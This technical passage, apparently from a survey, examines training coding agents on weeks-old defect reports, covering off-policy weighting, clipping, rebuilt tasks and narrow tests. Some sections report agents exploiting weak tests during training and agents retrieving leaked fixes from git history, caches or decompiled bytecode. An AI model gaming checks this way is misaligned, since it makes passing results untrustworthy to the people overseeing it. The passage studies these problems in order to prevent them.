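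| Updates between new weights | Learning rate 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 64 | stable | stable |
| 16 | 32 | 64 | 160 | stable |
| 32 | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

Training was stable when the interval multiplied by the learning rate was at most 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, and collapsed when the product was 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ or more. Doubling the interval therefore halved the highest stable learning rate. In later runs at an interval of 32, training was still stable at a product of 2.56 × 10⁻⁶ after about 1,400 updates.

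Among the runs that collapsed, the interval did not affect when they collapsed. Cutting the learning rate by a factor of ten delayed collapse from 32 updates to 320. A larger model from another family took twice as many updates to collapse but followed the same rule. Song and colleagues warn that a lower learning rate can merely postpone a collapse, and rewards may rise steadily in the meantime. A team that tests late penalties for a week and sees no harm may only have delayed the collapse.

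The collapse times are less exact than they look, because the researchers could record a collapse only when the generators received new weights. With an interval of 32 updates, the earliest collapse they could record was after 32 updates. Most settings also had just one run, although three repeats of the three-billion-parameter model at that interval gave identical times.

The numerical boundary doesn't carry over to other setups. Zheng and colleagues used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ with a lag of 256. The product of the two was 80 times the level at which the Llama models collapsed, yet GRPO lost accuracy without collapsing. They generated answers with a different old version of the model at each step, while Song and colleagues froze the generating version for the whole interval. The models, data and batches also differed. The finding that lag and learning rate have to be considered together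 is more likely to apply elsewhere.

### One method, two verdicts

Published comparisons of methods can depend as much on the test setup as on the methods. Zheng and colleagues found that M2PO was stable at a lag of 256 updates. Huang and colleagues ran it with its recommended limit of 0.04 on grade-school maths, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model and a lag of at most 12 updates. Accuracy dropped sharply, and the share of tokens the method kept varied widely, at times falling almost to zero. Lowering the lag to ten updates did not reliably help.

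Huang and colleagues suggest that mixing data of different ages may explain the difference. Zheng and colleagues used batches in which every answer was nearly the same age. In the other system, ages can vary within a batch, and a single answer can contain text from several versions of the model.

The hardware may also have contributed. Huang and colleagues ran this test on an older generation of graphics processors, which earlier work had linked to larger disagreements between serving and training software. Those disagreements can make training collapse even on fresh data. They chose the older processors as a stress test and say VCPO's advantage held in their checks elsewhere. Each update also used only 64 answers, compared with 512 in the tests by Zheng and colleagues, and a single large weight dominates a small batch more easily.

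M2PO did not collapse when Lei and colleagues tested it with a fixed delay. It averaged 58.5% on nearly fresh data and 56.9% on data 64 to 79 updates old. M2PO has done well in two tests with data of uniform age and badly in one with mixed ages, unusual hardware and small batches. Nobody has tested those three differences separately.

Late defect reports would normally produce batches of mixed ages. A six-week-old trajectory would join runs that are hours old, so tests in which all the runs in a batch are the same age may underestimate the risk of training on it. But a few old runs among hundreds of fresh ones influence the model less than a batch made up entirely of old data.

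### From updates to weeks

A lag of 256 updates can be an afternoon or most of a year, depending on how often the team updates its model.

| One update every | Updates in 42 days | Time to make 256 updates |
|---|---|---|
| minute | 60,480 | 4.3 hours |
| hour | 1,008 | 10.7 days |
| five hours | about 200 | 53 days |
| day | 42 | 256 days |

The five-hour row matches Cursor's fastest release pace only if each release contains a single update, and a release may contain hundreds. At one update a minute, the checkout report's lag would be more than 200 times the largest in these experiments. The lag would fall within the tested range at one update every five hours, provided the updates were similar in size to those in the experiments.

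The size of the updates matters because the change in the model's behaviour has to stay small. Suppose two teams have each made 200 updates since the agent wrote the checkout code, and both have runs of 20,000 tokens. One team used a low learning rate, and the variance of its log-ratio is 0.00002 per token. This gives a $\sigma^2$ of 0.4, and the archive keeps 67% of its effective sample size. The other team used larger steps, and its variance is 0.0005 per token, which gives a $\sigma^2$ of 10 and leaves 0.005%. Only the first team can use exact importance weights, even though both teams' reports are equally old by date and by version number.

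A team can measure staleness before training by having the current model rescore a random sample of the old version's runs, including runs that nobody complained about. The team then computes each run's total log-ratio and the effective sample size of the whole set. Using totals for whole runs avoids assuming that tokens change independently. If one run carries nearly all the weight, capping or clipping can't recover what the model would have learned from exact weights, and the team can only choose which bias to accept.

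### From maths answers to merged code

In all these experiments, the delay was fixed or capped and applied equally to right and wrong answers. In the tests by Zheng and colleagues, a batch contained eight answers to each problem, some better than average and some worse. An archive of defect reports, by contrast, contains only penalties, usually from one run per task, and the length of each delay depends on the defect.

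A maths problem also has the same correct answer after 256 updates, but the shop's code and the services it relies on may have changed by day 42. Tolerating data from an older policy does not correct for those changes.

The old data in these tests always came from an earlier stage of the same training run. If a company replaces its base model between day 0 and day 42, the policy changes much more than it would over several hundred small training steps, and none of the five studies tested such a replacement. The largest model they tested had 32 billion parameters, and the models' answers were at most about 20,000 tokens long, while an agent's run can be longer.

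Uncertainty about which commit caused a defect may be the problem that interacts worst with remedies for staleness such as clipping. The maths rewards were almost always right because they came from checking an answer, whereas tracing a defect to a commit often picks the wrong one. Clipping can stop randomly misplaced penalties from cancelling out.

In the earlier example, the team wrongly penalised all 1,000 old runs, and exact weights made the two effects cancel at 47.5 units each. Ordinary clipping, however, removes the penalties on the runs that omitted the key, which have a ratio of 0.125, and keeps the penalties on the other runs, which have a ratio of 1.583. The update therefore raises the log-odds of omitting the key by 47.5 units, which makes the current model more likely to charge customers twice.

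## Does a late penalty still correct the behaviour that caused the defect?

A late penalty works as intended when the current policy still writes roughly the code that the report is about. Otherwise it may do nothing, miss the flaw, or change behaviour that nobody complained about. The table is for a hypothetical day-0 policy that omitted the idempotency key in 40% of payment tasks.

| The current policy | Weight of an old omission | Effect of a weighted penalty | Effect of an unweighted penalty |
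|---|---|---|---|
| still omits the key in 40% of tasks, in similar code | about 1 | makes the omission less likely | the same |
| omits the key in 0.1% of tasks | 0.0025 | almost none | pushes against behaviour that has nearly gone |
| uses another payment library and omits the key there | near 0 | almost none, so the flaw remains | helps only if the lesson carries over to the new library |
| is a different model | near 0, or impossible to compute | almost none | pushes the new model away from text it never wrote |

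The old run is improbable under the current policy whether the flaw has faded or the model now makes the same mistake with another library, so a trainer can't use that low probability to tell which has happened. The team has to give the current model some payment tasks and check the code it writes.

### Why an unweighted penalty keeps pushing

A team might be tempted to skip the importance weights, so that the penalty applies in full even when the old code has become rare. For rewards of +1 and −1, Le Roux and colleagues show that unweighted training on old runs maximises

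$$\sum_{\tau\in T^+}P_b(\tau)\log P_\theta(\tau)\;-\;\sum_{\tau\in T^-}P_b(\tau)\log P_\theta(\tau)$$

where $T^+$ contains the rewarded runs and $T^-$ the penalised ones. Training can push a penalised run down indefinitely, because $-\log P_\theta(\tau)$ grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Cutting a penalised run's probability from 0.1% to 0.0001% raises that quantity by 6.9, exactly as much as cutting it from 100% to 0.1%. The agent's actual average reward would improve by no more than 0.002.

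The wasted penalty also affects the agent's other behaviours. Suppose the current agent handles a failed payment in one of three ways: it shows an error in 60% of tasks, retries with a key in 39.9%, and retries without a key in 0.1%. The model gives each option a score, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities. One unweighted unit step against the third option lowers its logit by 0.999 and raises the other two by 0.6 and 0.399, the current probabilities of those options.

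| Response to a failed payment | Before | After one unweighted step | After five unweighted steps | After one weighted step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show an error | 0.600 | 0.648 | 0.934 | 0.6001 |
| Retry with a key | 0.399 | 0.352 | 0.066 | 0.3989 |
| Retry without a key | 0.001 | 0.0002 | below 0.000001 | 0.0010 |

The first unweighted step lowers the probability of the faulty option by less than 0.1 percentage points but shifts almost five percentage points from correct retries to error messages. Error messages gain because they are now the most common option, and a penalty on any other option raises the most common one the most. If correct retries had been the most common, the same penalty would have reinforced them. The step changes almost nothing when it is given the proper weight of 0.0025, which is the faulty option's current probability (0.1%) divided by its probability on day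 0 (40%).

Real updates are far smaller than a unit step, and they act on tokens rather than whole designs, but unweighted penalties can still do serious damage. Le Roux and colleagues had Llama 3 8B write 16 answers to each of 7,473 grade-school maths problems, then trained it on those answers, using each one once. Accuracy rose at first and then collapsed, even though only about a third of the answers were wrong. By the end, most of the model's output on the test problems was degenerate. A team with thousands of defect reports therefore can't rely on using each report only once to avoid this problem.

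### Penalties that fade

The remedy that Le Roux and colleagues propose, Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE or TOPR, treats rewarded and penalised runs differently. A rewarded run gets a weight of 1 however old it is. A penalised run gets

$$w(\tau)=\min\left(\frac{P_\theta(\tau)}{P_b(\tau)},\,1\right)$$

so its influence fades as the policy moves away from it. They prove that this gives the objective an upper limit. If the weight had a minimum above zero, however small, the objective would be unbounded again whenever the data contained a penalty.

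If the omission has fallen from 40% of tasks to 5%, TOPR gives it the exact weight of 0.125. If it has risen from 5% to 40%, the exact weight is 8 but TOPR uses 1, so, like other caps, it under-penalises a flaw that has spread. Weights without the cap did just as well in the TOPR paper's ordinary setup, but the updates grew larger as the data aged. In a test with 60% negative examples (an archive of defect reports has 100%) and a looser separate limit on update size, training without the cap harmed the model. Invalid answers rose to 31%, from 12% for the original model, whereas TOPR still improved it.

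TOPR can also weaken penalties on long runs, even when the flaw has not changed. The answers in these tests had at most 512 tokens, whereas an agent's run may have tens of thousands. If unrelated changes in the model make the weights log-normal, most weights fall below 1 and a few very large ones keep the average at 1. The cap cuts those large weights down. In the earlier example of two teams with runs of 20,000 tokens, the variance of the log-weight, $\sigma^2$, was 0.4 for the team with small updates and 10 for the other. If the flaw had not changed, the first team's penalties would keep 75% of their total force and the second team's only 11%.

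*Breaking the Curse of Repulsion* (Huo, Wang et al., 2026) analyses what happens when a trainer repeatedly penalises the same action. The push on an action's logit is proportional to 1 minus the action's probability. For a rewarded action, the push shrinks as the action becomes more common, so the process limits itself. For a penalised action, this factor rises from 0.6 at a probability of 40% to 0.999 at 0.1%, so the penalty pushes hardest when the agent has almost stopped taking the action.

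They also work out when training on a fixed archive can settle. There is no stable stopping point if the penalties add up to more than the rewards, and even a much smaller total can prevent one. Suppose 10% of the rewarded runs omit the key because no test checked for it, and every penalised run omits it. If the penalties add up to 5% of the rewards, training settles on a policy that omits the key in 5.3% of tasks. If they add up to 10% or more, they cancel or outweigh all the reward that omissions receive, and training keeps lowering the omission's logit for as long as it uses the archive.

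Their method, DRPO, leaves penalties alone while the action is still reasonably likely and shrinks them exponentially after that:

$$\omega=\exp\left(-\lambda\,\max\left(0,\frac{D-D_0}{c}\right)\right),\qquad D=-\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

Here $D_0$ is the threshold, and $\lambda$ and $c$ set how fast the penalty fades beyond it. A threshold of $D_0=3$ corresponds to a probability of about 5%. With that threshold and $\lambda/c=1$, an action with a probability of 40% gets the full penalty, and one with a probability of 0.1% gets 2% of it. Repeated penalties still make the action rarer, but its probability falls polynomially instead of exponentially.

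The formula uses only the current policy's probability, so a team could use it without stored log-probabilities from day 0. But it penalises rare mistakes less than TOPR does. If the agent made a mistake in 0.1% of tasks on day 0 and still makes it at that rate, TOPR applies the whole penalty, while DRPO with these settings applies a fiftieth of it. Late reports may often concern such rare mistakes. The theorems also assume a frozen archive that the trainer can reuse indefinitely, with fixed advantages. A team that keeps adding fresh runs doesn't meet that assumption, although a steady stream of reports about one flaw comes close to repeated use of the same penalty.

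### When the agent no longer gets as far as the fault

A policy can also stop taking the steps that led to a fault without changing how it behaves at the fault. Tian, Xie and Wei (2026), in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, found that this can make training collapse. They trained a seven-billion-parameter maths model and made 1,024 updates from each batch of answers, so the last update used answers that were 1,023 updates old. With the usual clipping limits of 0.8 and 1.2, clipping excluded more and more tokens from training, and accuracy levelled off early. With limits of 0 and 5, the model learned quickly and then collapsed.

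Before each collapse, tokens from low-scoring answers became much less likely under the current policy. Tian and colleagues found the first token in each such answer whose probability had fallen to less than a ten-thousandth of its original value. Excluding from training only the tokens whose probability had fallen this far did not prevent the collapse, but excluding the other tokens after that first one did.

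In the payment-library example, the trainer applies the whole penalty for the omission, although the current agent rarely chooses that library. Because that choice is now rare, the token where the earlier agent made it has a tiny importance ratio and contributes little to the update. The harm comes from the many ordinary tokens after it.

The μ-GRPO method discards a whole low-scoring answer once any of its tokens has become that improbable, and keeps the wide clipping limits for everything else. It matched or beat standard GRPO on four of five models and cut training time by a factor of 1.53 on average.

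This rule would discard most old penalties on an agent's much longer runs. If one token in 20,000 has become that improbable, a run of 50,000 tokens has about an 8% chance of containing no such token. A single renamed function could be enough to get a run's penalty discarded. The team would avoid the collapse but would also lose the penalty for the missing key, even if the current agent still leaves the key out.

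### How much weight should old failures get?

In *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025) instead leave the old runs unweighted and define the advantage as the reward minus an adjustable baseline. If rewards are 0 or 1, the policy learns only from successes when the baseline is 0 and only from failures when it is 1. They argue that the baseline should be low because the current policy may be unlikely to repeat an old policy's failures, and so learns less from them.

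In their analysis, the trained policy is guaranteed to do at least as well as the old one if the baseline is below the old policy's average reward. Suppose the old policy retried with a key in 50% of tasks and showed an error in 10%, earning a reward of 1 in both cases, and omitted the key in the other 40%, earning 0. Its average reward was 0.6. The table shows the policies their formula gives if training runs until the policy stops changing.

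| Baseline | Retry with a key | Show an error | Retry without a key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83% | 17% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 97% | 3% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

At a baseline of 0.6, error messages disappear even though they earned the same reward as correct retries. That would be a loss if some payments should never be retried automatically.

This method does not help if the archive contains only defect reports. When every run has a reward of −1, the average reward is also −1, and any higher baseline loses the guarantee. A baseline of −1 makes every advantage zero, and a lower one makes every advantage positive, which would train the agent to imitate the faulty runs. For the method to help, the team has to include old runs that drew no complaints.

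Including old runs that drew no complaints has a drawback. Yao and colleagues show that lowering the baseline is equivalent to adding a term that makes the model imitate an older version's answers. Some of these runs contain the same missing key, which nobody has noticed yet, and the model would learn to imitate those too. Cao and colleagues interpret the lower baseline more favourably, as a form of pessimism, which in this field means caution about behaviour that is rare in the data. This caution is useful when the old policy was good, but there is less reason to keep a coding agent close to that policy after it has improved for six weeks.

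Le Roux and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion about the mix. In their experiments with TOPR, accuracy was highest when rewarded answers supplied only 10–20% of the total weight, and it dropped markedly above 50%. On the grade-school problems, they kept one correct answer per problem and filled the rest of the batch with wrong ones. After several rounds of training, accuracy reached 79.6% with this selection, compared with 75.4% with a random one.

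The two recommendations may be compatible, because TOPR's penalties fade as the model becomes less likely to give the old answers, while Arnal and colleagues apply theirs at full strength throughout. Large numbers of old failures can evidently be useful if their influence fades. But these wrong answers all came from recent versions of the same model and had reliable labels, which late defect reports often lack.

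Penalties can outweigh rewards even in ordinary training. In *BAPO*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2025) found that most tokens came from low-scoring answers, and that these tokens contributed most of the update. They attribute this to the model writing longer answers to hard problems and getting most problems wrong early in training. They warn that so many penalties can suppress neutral or even correct actions.

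Xi and colleagues also derive a rule for how updates affect entropy, which measures how widely a policy spreads its probability over different options. Penalising a likely token spreads the probability out, and penalising an unlikely one concentrates it, as in the example with three responses to a failed payment. A late penalty for a flaw that has since become unlikely therefore concentrates probability. When they loosened the clipping limits to allow more penalties on unlikely tokens, performance fell and the model lost variety faster. Allowing more rewards on unlikely tokens improved performance.

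BAPO adjusts both clipping limits at every update until rewarded tokens supply a chosen share of the total training signal. Raising the lower limit removes the penalised tokens whose probability has fallen furthest. In a batch that mixes late reports with fresh runs, this would first remove penalties for behaviour the agent has already moved away from.

A defect report usually concerns one run, so the penalty pushes the model away from that run without pointing it towards a better one. Group-based training normally offsets downward pushes with upward ones, because the model attempts the same task several times and the advantages add up to zero. Liu and colleagues explain in *ASymPO* that the two should therefore roughly balance, provided that the answers are about equally likely under the current policy.

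### Which old runs to leave out

A trainer can also leave out old runs altogether once the policy has moved too far from them. DeepSeek (2025), a Chinese AI company, does this only for low-scoring runs in the training of its model DeepSeek-V3.2. It drops a run with a negative advantage if

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}>\delta$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens and $\delta$ is a threshold. The probability $\pi_b$ comes from the serving software, so the check also covers disagreements between that software and the trainer. DeepSeek's reasoning is that a model learns most from its own mistakes, whereas mistakes that it would no longer make may mislead it. The company says that the rule made training more stable in some cases, but gives no figures.

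In *CARM*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) question both parts of this rule. They first object that increases and decreases cancel. If one token has become ten times as likely and another a tenth as likely, the average log-ratio is zero even though both have changed greatly. CARM averages the absolute log-ratios instead. Of 1,024 sampled answers, 195 passed a two-sided check based on the signed average but failed CARM's check, and only one passed CARM's but failed the signed check.

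They also tested whether a trainer should keep old answers that scored well. Using CARM's measure on a nine-billion-parameter model, they compared a filter applied to all answers with one applied only to low-scoring answers.

| Answers that the filter could drop | AIME competition maths | LiveCodeBench programming problems |
|---|---|---|
| All | 75.63% | 50.58% |
| Low-scoring only | 60.28% | 42.22% |

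The gaps are large. In the main experiments, the same model without such a filter averaged 70.42% on the maths problems and 38.46% on the programming problems. If the settings are comparable, filtering only low-scoring answers gave worse results than no filter in maths but better results in programming.

This is good evidence that old rewards, like old penalties, can do harm, but it doesn't show that DeepSeek's rule is bad. Zhang and colleagues used a strict threshold and their own measure, which also counts changes that made an answer more likely. Their filter dropped about 52% of this model's answers in the main experiments. A filter that strict, applied only to low-scoring answers, could remove a large share of the penalties and leave every reward, and that imbalance might explain the poor result. DeepSeek's rule is for penalties that have drifted far, and a looser threshold would remove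 fewer penalties.

The measure used to filter old runs also affects which defect penalties are kept. If a flaw has spread, the current policy may be more likely to produce the old run that contains it, which would make that run's penalty one of the most useful in the archive. DeepSeek's rule keeps the run because it drops only runs that have become less likely. CARM may drop it because it treats a large increase in probability like a large decrease.

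Neither measure can tell whether the flaw itself persists. Suppose a faulty run has 10,000 tokens and the threshold $\delta$ is 0.01.

| Change since day 0 | Average log-ratio | DeepSeek's rule | Does the agent still omit the key? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the omission has become rarer, from 40% to 5% | 0.0002 | keeps the penalty | seldom |
| The agent words everything differently, which makes the average log-ratio 0.02 | 0.02 | drops the penalty | as often as before |

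In the first row, averaging over 10,000 tokens hides the one decision that changed. In the second row, small differences in names and comments add up until the filter removes a penalty that the agent still needs. Exact weighting would lose that penalty too, because a total log-ratio of −200 makes the weight practically zero. The filter works correctly when the policy has stopped producing most of the run, including the flaw. If the team knows which lines contain the fault, it could measure the change on those lines alone, which would help when the comments differ but not when the payment library does.

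### Penalties that arrive after the fix

A long reporting delay can lead a team to keep correcting a problem it has already solved. Suppose an agent handles ten failed-payment tasks a day and omits the key in four of them. Each omission leads to a report 42 days later. The first reports arrive on day 42, and the team fixes the flaw that evening. Between days 43 and 84, the team receives another 168 reports about changes from days 1 to 42, although the agent now omits the key in only 0.1% of tasks.

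If each report has a weight of 0.0025, all 168 together count for less than half of one report. Suppose instead that the reports are unweighted, the agent chooses between the same three responses as before, and each report moves it by a twentieth of a unit step. By day 84, correct retries would have fallen from about 40% of tasks to well under 1%, and the agent would show an error almost every time. The team would have taught it to avoid retries, although the only fault was the missing key.

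Fresh training would counteract some of this if the tests reward a retry more than an error message. In a language model, however, a penalty on the faulty code also directly lowers the probability of many tokens that a correct retry needs, because both versions share the loop, the error handling and the payment call. Xi and colleagues found that penalties dominated their updates in maths training, but no experiment discussed here tested a backlog of late reports.

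Real delays vary, so the backlog takes longer to clear. If delays are exponential with an average of 30 days, and the agent introduces four defects a day that will later be reported, about 120 reports are outstanding at any time once the agent has been in use for several months. A quarter of them still haven't arrived 42 days after the fix. The backlog does no harm if the team stops using reports about a flaw once the current model no longer has it, but the team has to check the model's behaviour to know when that is. A fixed cut-off date could discard reports about a related flaw that the fix missed.

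### From one diff to a habit

A penalty applies to the tokens of one run, but the team wants to change what the agent does in other projects. Language models do generalise between similar tasks. Arnal and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning on them would otherwise be nearly impossible, because training includes only a handful of answers to any one prompt. In their example, practice on "Please solve 2 + 3 = ?" also helps with "Compute 2 + 3 = ?".

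The experiments with TOPR offer some evidence that penalties can change a habit. Le Roux and colleagues counted an answer as invalid if it lacked the phrase "The answer is". TOPR substantially reduced the share of invalid answers on 1,319 held-out test problems. In another experiment, they trained a model to check maths solutions, and the share of its verdicts that software couldn't read fell from 34.2% to 0.9%.

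Much of this change may have come from the rewarded answers, which all contained the required phrase. Training on the rewarded answers alone gave clearly lower accuracy, so the wrong answers also contributed, but that comparison doesn't separate the effect of the missing phrase from the effect of other errors. The habit was also easy to recognise because the same few words were missing each time, and the model saw thousands of examples of it, whereas a defect report provides only one.

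A missing idempotency key is harder to penalise because no token in the code represents it. The nearest token is the bracket that closes the payment call where a key could have gone. Suppose the current model closes the call there 95% of the time, adds a key 3% of the time and adds a time limit 2% of the time. A unit step against the bracket changes these figures to about 94.6%, 3.2% and 2.1%. The penalty barely lowers the bracket's probability because the model is nearly certain of it, and it raises the probability of the useless time limit proportionally almost as much as that of the key.

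One report therefore does little, even when the flaw persists and the old run gets full weight. Many reports would have a larger effect, but they would also penalise everything else the faulty runs have in common. Whether the agent learns to add a key, avoid the library or never retry depends on which alternatives it is already likely to choose and on what the rest of its training rewards.

A team could check whether the penalties corrected the behaviour by testing the model before and after applying them. The tests would include the original checkout task, payment tasks that use other libraries, and tasks where a plain retry is safe, such as fetching a list of past orders. If the penalised model adds an idempotency key only in the original task, it has learned to avoid one piece of code. If it also adds keys with the other libraries and still retries the order list, the penalties have corrected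 the habit. If it stops retrying the order list, the team has over-corrected.

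## What else can be done with a late defect report?

The team learns from the double-charge report that a lost reply must not lead to a second charge. This rule holds however much the model has changed. The team can turn it into a test, a label for a defect predictor, a corrected example or a written hint, none of which needs the old run's token probabilities.

### Attempting the old task again

To rebuild the task, the team restores the day-0 snapshot and adds a test with a fake provider that charges the card and then drops the reply. The current policy then makes eight attempts at the original request, which was to make the checkout more reliable. An attempt earns a reward of 1 only if it passes the original tests as well as the new one. The original tests still matter because an agent could pass the new test by never retrying.

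The current policy writes all eight attempts, so the data are on-policy. Suppose five attempts include an idempotency key and three omit it. If each attempt's baseline is the average reward of the other seven, the five get an advantage of 0.43 and the three get −0.71. The update now favours retries with a key over retries without one, a preference the day-0 tests could not produce.

How much the policy learns depends on how often it still makes the mistake. The table assumes that the attempts differ only in whether they include the key.

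| The current policy omits the key in | Chance that all eight attempts get the same reward |
|---|---|
| 0.1% of attempts | 99%, nearly always because all pass |
| 5% of attempts | 66%, because all pass |
| 40% of attempts | 2% |
| 95% of attempts | 66%, because all fail |

Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *LEGO-RL* that a group with equal rewards contributes nothing to the update. In the first row that is the right result, because there is almost no flaw left to correct and the agent's other behaviour stays the same. In the last row, however, the model rarely writes the solution it needs to learn from. With 32 attempts instead of eight, the chance that all fail drops to 19%, but the team pays for four times as many runs.

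*Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (Patel, Liao and colleagues, 2026) presents 212 tasks of this kind, built from public projects. Each task combines a merged change with tests from a later change that fixed a defect in it. The median gap between the two changes was 88 days. Eleven models received the original task and the repository as it stood before the first change. On average, they completed the task in 60.7% of cases, but completed it and avoided the later defect in only 14.8%. The best model, Claude Opus 5, did both in 24.5% of cases.

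These figures suggest that many late reports concern faults that current models would still introduce. They don't show how often a model repeats its own old mistakes, because the original changes came from the projects' contributors. The models did worse on defects that silently produce wrong results (12.5%) than on those that raise an error (18.5%), and silent defects probably take the longest to be reported.

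An agent would learn nothing from some of these tasks, even with many attempts. In one, the agent has to reorder some steps in a Python library that calls a function supplied by the user. That function may return a generator, whose values can be read only once, and after the reordering the library reads them twice. The fix takes one line, but all eleven models missed the problem.

The team could instead have the current policy repair the faulty code. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) similarly turns an agent's failed repair attempts into new bugs for training. But repair may be too easy to teach a strong model much. When Patel and colleagues described the defects to five of their models, the models fixed 91.2% of them. When nobody mentioned the defect, the same five models completed the original task and avoided it only 19.9% of the time.

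### Old snapshots and leaked fixes

Rebuilding often fails before any training starts. Patel and colleagues began with 11,609 candidate pairs of changes and kept 2,262 after checking that each pair concerned a real, foreseeable defect and came with tests. Of those, 815 ran and gave the expected test results, and 492 of these (4% of the original candidates) also had a usable task description. In *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* (2026), 75 of 501 known Python bugs were usable. The study excluded 209 bugs from projects with native extensions (compiled components), 129 without a linked public report, and 49 whose environments failed.

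An old bug may appear only in a particular environment, with a certain version of the code, certain build settings and tools the project no longer uses. *SEC-bench Pro* (2026), a collection of security tasks, calls rebuilding hundreds of these environments by hand infeasible and uses coding agents instead. A team that saves a working container (the code packaged with everything it needs to run) at each merge should lose far fewer tasks than researchers who reconstruct other people's projects years later.

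In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Code Repair* (2025), Zhu, Karpovich and colleagues at LinkedIn made about 1,000 real issues more reproducible by pinning all dependency versions and turning off automatic upgrades. Their trained models did well in the training environment, but the gains did not transfer to a different one. The same could happen to an agent that learns to add keys in a six-week-old snapshot, so the team should also test it on the shop's current code.

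A rebuilt environment may also contain the answer. If the team copies the whole version history, the agent can retrieve the day-43 repair with one Git command. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) removes later commits from the history and turns off network access where a task doesn't need it. The agents still searched the history in 21% of runs, but these runs succeeded slightly less often than average, which suggests that the clean-up worked. In another 4% of runs, the agent found another copy of the solution, and 72% of those runs passed, compared with 60% overall.

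Deleting the obvious files doesn't always remove the answer. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes training tasks in which the agent had to rebuild a feature removed from a project. In one case, the model recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover type-checking cache. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third-party library's interface. In the checkout task, a cached copy of the repaired payment module would also reveal the fix.

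### Tests that fit one fix too closely

A test taken from the eventual fix can reject other correct solutions. Suppose the day-43 test requires the payment request to carry a key made from the order number. An agent that generates a random key and reuses it on the retry would also prevent the double charge, but its solution would fail the test. A better test counts the charges that the fake provider records.

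This kind of error is common in training data. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, audited SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks taken from public projects. They used two families of language models to look for overly narrow tests, then confirmed each suspected error by writing a reasonable alternative fix and running the tests on it. Of the 2,001 tasks they judged, 55% had a test that rejected such a fix. One task required a warning message to match the original developer's wording, which the agent never saw.

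A trainer can't filter out these tasks by dropping the ones the model never solves. The most harmful tests are those that reject only some correct solutions, because the rewards then differ for reasons unrelated to quality. Tasks that had this fault and that the model sometimes solved supplied about a fifth of the groups that changed the model. Zhang, Xu and colleagues removed or repaired faulty tasks. Models trained on the resulting set scored 2.4 and 2.7 percentage points higher on two held-out benchmarks than models trained on a matched set of original tasks.

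If a language model writes the test, the team has to check it. In *EXECCRITIC* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a 35-billion-parameter model wrote tests from issue descriptions. Only 22.2% of its tests failed on the faulty code and passed on the reference fix, although training raised this to 62.2%. Another agent solved 57.3% of tasks when the untrained model's tests guided its repairs, and 61.2% without them. A team with a late defect report already has the repaired code, so it can discard any test that doesn't fail on the faulty version and pass on the repaired one.

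It also has to run the new test on different correct solutions. Lu, Mao and colleagues did this while training a four-billion-parameter model in *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (2026). When an agent exploited a weakness in a task's tests or files, another model proposed a change to the environment. The change took effect only if the exploit then failed and known good solutions still passed. For the checkout, the new test would have to reject the day-0 patch and accept several solutions with a working key.

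Their experiment also compared repairing the environment with penalising the agent. With neither remedy, 36.9% of runs exploited a weakness during training. Both remedies used the same detector, and both almost eliminated the exploits. But the model trained in repaired environments solved 46.7% of 120 new tasks at least once in eight tries, compared with 38.3% for the model trained with penalties. This supports fixing a faulty test over penalising the agent for exploiting it, although the exploits were shortcuts found in fresh data, not defects discovered weeks later.

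The evidence that stricter tests make agents write more careful code is weaker. Zhang, Xu and colleagues found that 26.1% of the distinct patches that passed the audited tests were wrong. They added tests that caught about a quarter of these patches, much as a late report adds a test for a missed fault. In two comparisons, the model trained with the new tests passed them only 0.4 and 1.8 percentage points more often than the model trained without them. Scores on held-out benchmarks didn't change detectably either, but those benchmarks' tests also miss wrong patches.

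The two studies differ in how much of the reward came from the faults. When Lu and colleagues trained their model without a remedy, about two thirds of its runs exploited the tests by the end of training, so closing the gaps in the tests removed most of its reward. In the SWE-Gym experiment, the extra tests covered 143 of 512 tasks and rejected about 19% of the passing patches on those tasks. A handful of rebuilt defects may therefore be too few to change an agent's habits in ordinary training.

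### Predicting defects before anyone reports them

A team with thousands of past reports could train a model to predict whether a new change is defective, and use the prediction as an immediate reward. The agent then trains on fresh runs, but the predictor has learned from changes that older agents made. Its most recent labels also leave out defects that nobody has found yet.

Suppose the older agents omitted the key mainly when they used one payment library. The predictor may learn to associate defects with that library instead of the missing key. It would then give the current agent a high reward for omitting the key with another library and a low reward for using the original library correctly. Collecting fresh trajectories wouldn't correct these rewards, because the predictor learned from the older agents' work.

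In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used records of coding agents in real use to train a critic, a model that scores an agent's work. They divided the records into 151,837 segments, each running from a user's request until the agent finished. The labels were whether the project merged the change and what share of the agent's code survived in the merged version. Only 4% of the segments had a survival label, so the critic also learned to predict 24 features of the interaction that a language model had labelled, such as insufficient testing.

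The critic doesn't predict later failures. The checkout change would have a survival score of 1, because the project merged it intact and the defect appeared afterwards. Even at predicting survival at the merge, the critic was only modestly accurate. Given one segment whose code had fully survived and one whose code had not, the best critic ranked the first higher 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A critic trained only on benchmark tasks did so 45% of the time.

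The critics were also less reliable when the agent changed. When a critic trained without the 24 features chose among four attempts at a task, its choices succeeded 7.0 percentage points more often than random ones for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but 8.1 points less often for Claude Opus 4.5. Training the critic to predict the features as well made the results more consistent, with gains of 3.9 points for Sonnet and 2.6 for Opus. A defect predictor would probably have the same problem after several weeks of updates to the agent, and a larger one after a change of base model.

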